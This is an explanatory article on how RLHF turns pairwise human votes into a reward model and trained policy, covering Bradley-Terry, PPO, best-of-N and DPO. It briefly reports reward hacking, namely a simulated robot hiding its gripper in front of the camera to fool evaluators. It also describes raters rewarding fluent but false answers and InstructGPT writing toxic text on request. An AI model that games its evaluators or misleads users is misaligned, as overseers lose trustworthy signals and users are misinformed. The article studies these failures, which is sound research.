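# Human preference comparisons in RLHF: do they improve alignment as well as capability?

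## What is a preference comparison, and what would it mean for it to improve alignment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. These judgments are usually preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

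Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might well continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old, as the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike points out in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF, begins its answer like this in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Someone who reads the two texts side by side and picks the second has made one preference comparison. It records the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not whether the reader chose the winner because it was clearer or simply because it was on topic. Most real comparisons are closer than this one, because both answers tend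 to come from models that already follow instructions.

The person voting is called a rater. Raters are either annotators, whom a developer pays and instructs to judge answers, or users rating answers to their own requests.

GPT-3's seemingly obtuse reply follows from its training. GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict text, and on a web page a request like the one above may well appear in a list of similar requests. Predicting the next word on the internet is different from safely doing what a user wants, as OpenAI noted in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model is trained further to imitate them. But the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning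 to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and it pushes the model to copy careless examples along with good ones. Comparisons add information that the examples lack about which of the model's own answers people prefer.

To use that information, developers treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training then shifts probability towards answers with a high reward, which is a number assigned to each answer. People could not judge every answer the policy produces in training, so a reward model assigns these numbers. Developers train the reward model on the recorded votes, using a formula that converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater picks one over the other.

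### Why people compare instead of scoring

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward that a programmer can write down, such as the points in a video game. Nobody has a good formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings would often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing the task as intended. The researchers' best-known case was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a product of backward roll and weighted terms for height and movement. The robot trained on that reward did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human choices, which took a person under an hour to make.

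The same problem is worse for text. The standard automatic measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who wants tips for a date at the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago, while another's mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. Most people can quickly say which summary would better serve a reader who never sees the post, but a count of shared words is a poor guide to their answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) argued more generally that they expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult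 to formalize".

People could still express those intuitions as grades, say from 1 to 7, but grades are often inconsistent. One annotator's 5 may be another's 6, and the same annotator may grade more harshly after a run of good answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) mentions that in early experiments people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number. Christiano and colleagues also found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. Because this argument rests on the inconsistency of human scores, the case for comparisons is weaker when scores are reliable. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward, training on comparisons still worked much better than training on scores in simulated robot tasks, but neither was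 consistently better in Atari games.

A drawback of comparisons is that they record which answer is better but not how good either one is, so one of two bad answers still wins. Developers have partly made up for this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators grade each answer from 1 to 7 and flag specific faults, such as harmful advice, before ranking the answers. Bai and colleagues let annotators mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but used these marks only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

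### Capability, and three targets for alignment

Capability is how well a model can do tasks, whatever ends they serve. Writing flawless code is a capability even when the code is a virus. Alignment is how far a model's behaviour accords with a stated target, and the term is incomplete without one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes alignment as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. It then lists what this leaves open, including whether the ranking should reflect people's preferences as they stand, idealised preferences, wellbeing or ethics; whether users', developers' or humanity's ranking counts; and how a developer should combine rankings that disagree.

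Philosophers have split the possible targets finely. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. For judging RLHF, three coarser targets do most of the work:

- **Rater approval:** the model gives the answers that raters pick.
- **The user's intention:** the model does what the person who wrote the prompt was trying to get done, including what they left unsaid.
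- **Wider social values:** the model behaves in ways that the people its answers affect could accept, including those who never typed a prompt.

A test item by Anthropic researchers, which Bai and colleagues reprint, shows how an annotator can approve of an answer that doesn't give the user what they wanted. A user asks for help understanding how a US presidential election works. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer cites a government website and fluently explains the Electoral College, but it says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. An annotator in a hurry may well choose the fluent answer, even though it misinforms the user.

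Suppose the user instead wants a convincing leaflet with a false polling date to send to supporters of the other party. A model that writes it well does exactly what the user intends, and an annotator judging only helpfulness might approve, but the voters who receive the leaflet would have good reason to object.

A business that builds on a language model is another party with its own interests. Ouyang and colleagues note that it may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. The annotators could not have caught this because they did not see the context in which anyone would use an answer.

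People do not always choose what they value. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and concludes that people need to settle collectively on the principles an AI system should follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who may click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects what they value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences, which rest on a person's current understanding of the options, from values, which are supposed to be what the person really cares about. A preference comparison is even narrower than a click, because the rater, often choosing on behalf of a stranger, picks between two texts that someone else supplied. The reward model then generalises from many such choices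 to answers that no one has judged. Errors can enter both when raters turn what they value into choices and when the reward model learns from those choices.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

In 2021 and 2022, developers needed criteria that annotators could apply in practice. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an aligned assistant is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests towards a better approach. An honest one gives accurate information, admits what it does not know, and is correct about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with consequential advice. Askell and colleagues chose these words because they were simple and memorable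 and seemed to capture most of what people want from an aligned assistant. They also considered a fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them.

Helpfulness mostly concerns the user's intention, harmlessness mostly concerns everyone else, and honesty matters to both, so the three words do not match the three targets one to one. The words also don't establish which quality takes priority when they conflict. Askell and colleagues thought that a more careful definition might remove conflicts within one person's interests, but that conflicts between people would remain, because any two people have at least some desires or values that clash. They left responsibility for the definition of alignment to whoever deploys a system.

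Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI adopted the same three words, but had further difficulty measuring honesty. Honesty means saying what one believes, and they had no way to read a model's beliefs. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are correct. Their main measure of helpfulness was annotators' preference, though they acknowledged that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author meant. Researchers can therefore state the user's intention as their target and still mostly measure annotators' approval.

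### From simulated robots to assistants

Researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly in small or simple settings. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind (DeepMind, 2017). They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward or game score from the learning system. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or declared the pair impossible to compare, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy on the reward model's scores, and they sent new clips from the improving policy back to the contractors. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots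 performed almost as well as when trained on the true reward, but the Atari results were more uneven.

The same project produced an early example of evaluators approving behavior that failed at the task. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's researchers fixed this without changing the training method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

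Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI moved to text in 2019, training GPT-2 to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Their annotators chose the best of four texts, so each reading of the prompt covered more options. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose votes trained it, because a good result shows that the model fits the group's judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what matters. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and had annotators compare pairs of texts. They supervised the annotators much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, because annotators in the earlier project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought poor.

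Two studies from 2022 extended the method from single tasks to general assistants, and both teams included authors of the 2017 paper.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank four to nine model answers per prompt. Most of the ranked prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers aimed to align the model with the user's intention, but wrote that the procedure aligns it to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves.

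To build Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues had annotators hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and choose between two replies at each turn. For one set of votes, annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply; for the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the annotators decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant.

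### Two claims to test

Developers have since added other training signals, including written principles that a model applies in a person's place, but the case for preference comparisons still rests on two claims. The capability claim is that training on comparisons makes a model better at the tasks people bring to it. The alignment claim is that the same training makes a model better behaved. To test the alignment claim, researchers must first choose a target, because a model may move closer to what annotators approve of while getting no better, or even getting worse, at doing what users intend or what a society could accept.

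Votes alone are not enough to settle either claim, because an answer can win a comparison by being more competent, more considerate of other people, or more pleasing to the person voting. A test of usefulness therefore needs tasks whose results someone can check without relying on the raters, and a test of behaviour needs cases where pleasing the rater, serving the user and respecting everyone else call for different answers.

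## How do pairwise votes become a reward, and the reward a trained model?

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with separate sets of about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Only the first two steps needed human labels.

Ouyang and colleagues explain that the roughly 40 annotators wrote most of the 13,000 prompts because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. That changed once customers could try an early InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing models. Customers supplied four fifths of the reward model's prompts and all of those for reinforcement learning. Almost all the prompts were in English, and nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

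### From a ranking to pairs

For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

That count overstates how much they learned. Usually only one annotator ranked the answers to a prompt, to save money, and an annotator who misread the prompt could get dozens of pairs wrong. The pairs also overlap, since each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them once, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training votes too closely and predicted new ones worse. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch, which also reduced computation because the reward model processed each answer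 only once.

The votes also depend on the instructions annotators receive. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore trained on votes that followed different priorities from those used to judge the finished model.

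Other developers collect votes differently. Some let annotators declare a tie, while Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so annotators had to prefer one answer. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone eventually reduces these judgments to one chosen and one rejected answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To build the reward model, OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The input is a prompt with an answer, and the output is the answer's score. At first the number means nothing. Training ties it to the votes through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

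P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The function σ converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability of picking A is 50%. If A leads by one point it is 73%, by two points 88%, and by three points 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, averaged over all pairs:

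loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 pick A. With equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. A one-point lead for A lowers it to 0.58, but a three-point lead raises it to 0.86, because the model then gives the 27 votes for B a very low probability. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of votes matches the actual share.

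Reward models are almost never trained on 100 votes per pair. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast their data with that of chatbot arenas, where the public votes between competing models' answers. One arena ranked 130 models from 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in more than 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once.

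The loss on a single vote keeps falling as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, so one vote alone sets no limit on the gap. The gap stays limited because one network scores every answer, and a vote for a chatty answer on one prompt counteracts a vote for a terse answer on a similar prompt. This constraint weakens if the network sees the same votes often enough to memorise them. OpenAI found that several passes over the data quickly led to overfitting, and trained its reward model for only one pass.

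### Only differences in score mean anything

Predicted votes depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the example answers written by annotators averaged zero.

The constant added to the rewards can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this changes neither the predicted votes nor the trained policy. If a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and an explanation of a tax form written for another scores 1, the votes don't imply that the poem is better.

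The reward gap between two answers to the same prompt measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the correctly spelled one, so the gap will be large. If two medical answers differ only in the dose of a drug and few annotators know the right dose, the votes will split about evenly and the gap will be close to zero, even though the wrong dose could kill someone.

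### What the formula takes for granted

Sun and colleagues set out the conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula would describe annotators exactly. Every answer would need a fixed true value, which each annotator would perceive with some personal error. The difference between an annotator's errors on two answers would have to follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, for every prompt, pair and annotator. The choice of curve is partly a matter of convenience. Using the normal distribution instead gives a formula that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that each choice of curve gives a different training loss.

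Giving every answer a fixed score is probably a bigger problem than the shape of the curve, because it puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale of quality, which rules out cycles. People might prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is kinder, and no three scores can reproduce those votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the formula. One alternative, which the paper calls Nash learning, drops the scores and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the votes against those of any other policy.

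The formula also assumes that all raters share the same hidden preferences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A 73% vote for one answer can mean that everybody leans slightly towards it, or that 73% of people firmly want it and 27% firmly object. The reward model learns a one-point lead in either case, which matters a good deal when raters hold different values.

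Finally, the model assumes that the noise in votes depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. For a given gap, it treats a tired annotator as no more likely than a careful one to pick the weaker answer, and a legal question as no harder to judge than a limerick. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the gap by a reliability number for each annotator. If the true gap is one point, an annotator with reliability 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and one with reliability 2 does so 88% of the time. But a single number per person can't capture that an annotator may be good at judging code and poor at judging medical advice.

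John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. Lambert's criticism is harsher, arguing that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters. Their preferences drift while they work, change with how someone frames the question, and mix many qualities that one number cannot separate. This is a good reason not to treat a reward as a measure of what people value, but a weaker reason not to use one. A formula can be wrong about how people choose and still put most pairs of answers in the right order, and researchers can measure how often it does.

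### How noisy the votes are

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A separate group, who produced no training data and did not have to pass OpenAI's screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Comparing responses was evidently hard even for experts, since OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other about 73% of the time on the earlier, narrower task of judging summaries.

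Only some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset, because two reasonable annotators can prefer different responses. Agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate either, since annotators can all believe the same confidently stated mistake.

To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split the annotators who supplied the training votes into five groups. They trained a reward model on the votes of four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the votes from the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of those from the group left out.

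Annotators disagree with each other, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard, 72.6% agreement between annotators would mean that about 84% of them side with the majority each time, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If annotators were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no model could predict more than 72.6% of their choices. The reward model's score of 72.4% could therefore be almost as good as possible, or as much as 11 points short. Several votes on each pair would have helped to determine which, but most pairs had only one.

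The small drop for the group left out suggests that the reward models mostly learned tastes the annotators shared, rather than individual quirks. But the same company had hired, screened and instructed all five groups, so the test could not show whether people outside that pool would vote the same way.

### From reward to policy

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. But the reward model has only learned from answers like those the annotators saw, and its scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from them. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy π is trained to maximise the average, over prompts x and its own answers y, of

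r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that comes out of supervised fine-tuning, and π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, producing that answer costs 2.3β points. A smaller β makes departures cheaper and so means stronger optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues mention another benefit of the penalty, which is that it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

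This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose the model could give only three answers to the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. A simple answer scores 2, a correct but technical one scores 1, and an off-topic one scores 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the simple answer should beat the technical one in 73% of votes and the off-topic one in 88%. The starting model gives the simple answer 20% of the time, the technical one 50% and the off-topic one 30%. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.48, 0.5 × e = 1.36 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Dividing each weight by their total, 3.14, gives the new probabilities, shown here beside those for two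 other values of β.

| Answer | Score | Starting probability | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Technical | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Most raters would vote against the technical answer, but at β = 1 it remains almost as common as the simple one because the starting model gave it much more often. In this idealised form, training on votes reweights the answers the model could already produce, so no reward can raise the probability of an answer that started at zero.

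The middle column is the best compromise for β = 1. If the policy stays where it started, its average reward is 0.9 and it has no penalty, for a total of 0.9. If it always gives the simple answer, the reward rises to 2 but the penalty is 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The middle column's probabilities in the table give an average reward of 1.375 and a penalty of 0.232, for a total of 1.143.

The general proof starts by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective for each prompt into β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Since Z does not depend on the policy and a divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π*. In the example, β log Z is the logarithm of 3.14, which is again 1.143.

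Real answers run to hundreds of words, so nobody can list every possible answer and compute Z. Developers instead approach the optimum by trial and error. OpenAI did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then makes the words of the answer more likely if the score was above the estimate and less likely if it was below. It also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

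For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran this loop 256,000 times, or about eight times per prompt, with β = 0.02. It used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, because a 175-billion-parameter reward model had proved unstable. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text to stop the policy from getting worse at standard language tests. Reinforcement learning for the largest policy took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

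A β of 0.02 is a light penalty. If one answer scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other would, at the exact optimum, be e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times what they were before training. Any particular hundred-word answer starts out with a minute probability, so this factor is less extreme than it looks. But PPO moves in small steps, and the policy probably stopped well short of the optimum, so how long a developer trains can matter as much as the choice of β.

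Developers can also repeat the cycle with votes on the new policy's answers. OpenAI did some of this for InstructGPT, but most of the votes were on answers from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the best of N

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which requires no further training of the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With the moon-landing probabilities and N = 4, the user gets the simple answer 59% of the time, the technical one 40% and the off-topic one less than 1%. The user sees an off-topic answer only if all four attempts are off topic.

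Liu and colleagues note that the method works with almost any model. But it has to generate N answers to every question, whereas reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation once and nothing extra afterwards. Like β in training, N controls how strongly the method favors high scores. A larger N favors them more, including scores that are high by mistake.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would change nothing, while in reinforcement learning it would have the same effect as halving β. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model for best-of-N does not need the Bradley-Terry formula, since any method that gets the order right will do. They tried an ordinary classifier, which learns to predict from an answer alone whether it won its comparison. In more than 12,000 runs with N = 500, the classifier generally did better, except when fewer than about 10%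 of the votes were wrong. However, the researchers used other reward models in place of human annotators and added the errors artificially. Real annotators make mistakes that follow patterns, and a classifier may perform less well with those.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the equation r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, which expresses the reward through the policy that is best for it. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. That leaves a gap in reward that depends only on how much more or less likely the policy has made each answer. Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

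loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

In the moon-landing example, the gaps between the original scores can be recovered from the changes in the answers' probabilities. At β = 1, the simple answer went from 0.20 to 0.47, and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.857. The same calculation gives −0.143 for the technical answer and −1.143 for the off-topic answer. These are the original scores of 2, 1 and 0 with 1.143 subtracted from each, so the gaps are unchanged, and so are the predicted votes. This is what Rafailov and colleagues meant by the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

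Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO needs no value function and no new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and matched or beat it at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

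RLHF and DPO can give different results even though they have the same optimum. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to what each network can represent. With unlimited votes and networks flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods do equally well. DPO has the advantage when the reward model is too limited to capture the true reward, because DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, whereas RLHF has the advantage when the policy is too limited, because it can still learn the right reward and then find the best policy the network can represent. With few votes, RLHF can also need far less data than DPO, at least in a simple case that Shi and colleagues constructed, where only a few features of an answer matter.

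These results have conflicting implications for InstructGPT. Its 6-billion-parameter reward model looks like a bottleneck for its 175-billion-parameter policy, which would favour DPO, but most pairs had a single vote, which would favour a separate reward model.

DPO's other weakness is that it normally learns from a fixed set of answers. As the policy changes, it starts to write answers that nobody has voted on. PPO has the reward model score these new answers, though the scores may be wrong, while DPO has no information about them. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so training can reduce the loss while making the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Raheja and Pochhi call this likelihood displacement and link it to the limits of fixed data. Online or iterative DPO, a common remedy, generates new pairs with the current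 policy, collects votes on them and trains again.

### Current variants

Raheja and Pochhi's survey sorts the many descendants of DPO by three choices: how votes relate to quality, what keeps the policy near its starting point, and whether training uses old answers or fresh ones. Four of the best known are these:

| Method | Data | Main change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | Pairs | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, so that a one-sided vote does not push them ever further apart |
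| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) | Single answers marked good or bad | Needs no pairs, and weighs good and bad marks differently |
| Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) | Pairs | Drops the starting model and averages over an answer's length, to counter a bias towards long answers |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Pairs | Combines supervised fine-tuning and learning from votes in one stage |

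KTO suits companies with many users because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button produces exactly the data it needs. Liu and colleagues describe doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), which is accurate given enough data if either the model of people's votes or the estimate of the starting policy is correct.

None of these changes settles whose votes should count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO removes the explicit reward model but does not solve the problem of combining different people's preferences. The disagreement that a reward model would have averaged into a score directly shapes the policy instead.

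Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a prominent newer reinforcement learning method. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the others'. The scores can come from any source, including a reward model trained on votes. In systems such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they often come instead from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human votes, because a program can verify a sum but not whether an explanation suits a six-year-old.

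## Why might the same votes make a model both more useful and better behaved?

A program that checks a sum tests one thing, whereas a person comparing two answers can weigh accuracy, tone and possible harm together. That is the main reason to expect one set of votes to improve both usefulness and behaviour. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A base model already has abilities, and knows social norms, that predicting text does not make it use for the person asking.
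2. People can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one.
3. Raters mark down falsehood, rudeness and harm as well as unhelpfulness, when they notice them.
4. The reward model carries these judgments over to prompts that no rater has seen.

If all four assumptions hold, training on votes should make the model more likely to give the helpful and considerate answers it could already write. The evidence is much better for some of these assumptions than for others.

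### What a base model already knows

Askell and colleagues gave base models a 4,600-word prompt, written ad hoc by two of the researchers, containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. The assistant in these conversations never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the models must have already learned from ordinary text how such an assistant would react.

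A prompt also helped GPT-3 follow instructions. Two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for a good introductory text, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with this prompt only 71% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates correspond to leads of 1.7 and 0.9 points. The prompt closed about half the gap without changing the model, so GPT-3 must already have had the ability needed for that half.

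OpenAI reached a similar view because the training used far less computing and data than GPT-3's original training. OpenAI reasoned that it could therefore teach the model few new skills, and described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The prompt is better evidence for this view, since a small amount of training on the right material can still teach something new.

Annotators preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. The small model almost certainly knew less, but it probably won because it more often attempted what the prompt asked for. Its win is poor evidence that it was more capable, but it does provide good evidence that GPT-3 was not making full use of its abilities.

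### Recognising a better answer

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary. A model trained to imitate these summaries will tend to write about as well as those users. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon et al.) reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on votes outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. Annotators also preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. Evidently, annotators could recognise summaries better than the examples, and the model learned to write them. However, summaries written quickly at the end of a post are not a very high standard to beat.

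InstructGPT faced a harder test, because OpenAI had screened and paid the people who wrote the examples it learned from. Annotators still preferred it 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated those examples. They preferred it 78% and 79% of the time to two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on large public collections of language tasks. Those collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A program can't mark a story about a bear who befriends a seal against a single right answer, but most readers can tell whether the story is good or dull.

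Votes help less when an answer is simply right or wrong. Askell and colleagues trained some models to imitate good answers and others to tell better answers from worse ones. The second method worked much better than imitation for tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summaries, but made little difference for tasks such as judging whether code passes its tests. It also made little difference on four of their five ethics datasets, which contain questions with two possible answers, such as whether an action is acceptable. If harmlessness is mostly a matter of knowing when to refuse, comparisons may add less to it than to helpfulness.

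### What raters notice

Raters respond to more than usefulness. Annotators judged InstructGPT's answers more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's, more likely to follow explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and less likely to contain invented facts. They also checked for more serious faults, such as insulting a protected group or encouraging violence, but these came up too rarely with customers' prompts for Ouyang and colleagues to find significant differences. Votes on everyday requests may therefore contain little information about serious harm, even when raters are careful.

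Some harms are not visible in the answer. OpenAI at first asked annotators to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

Raters can favor a faulty answer when too few of them notice the fault. Suppose two answers explain how to claim a tax refund, and the clearer one gives the wrong deadline. Raters who miss the mistake pick the clearer answer 73% of the time, and raters who spot it always pick the other. If 10% spot it, the clearer answer still gets 66% of the votes. Until about 32% of raters spot the mistake, that answer keeps its majority and the reward model learns to score it higher, even though every rater cares about the truth and votes honestly.

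Votes may also fail to correct a fault that raters notice, if their instructions give it little weight. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they produced training data for InstructGPT, and the finished model usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. When a prompt explicitly requested toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Following instructions better is an improvement for the user, but probably not for the people the text insults.

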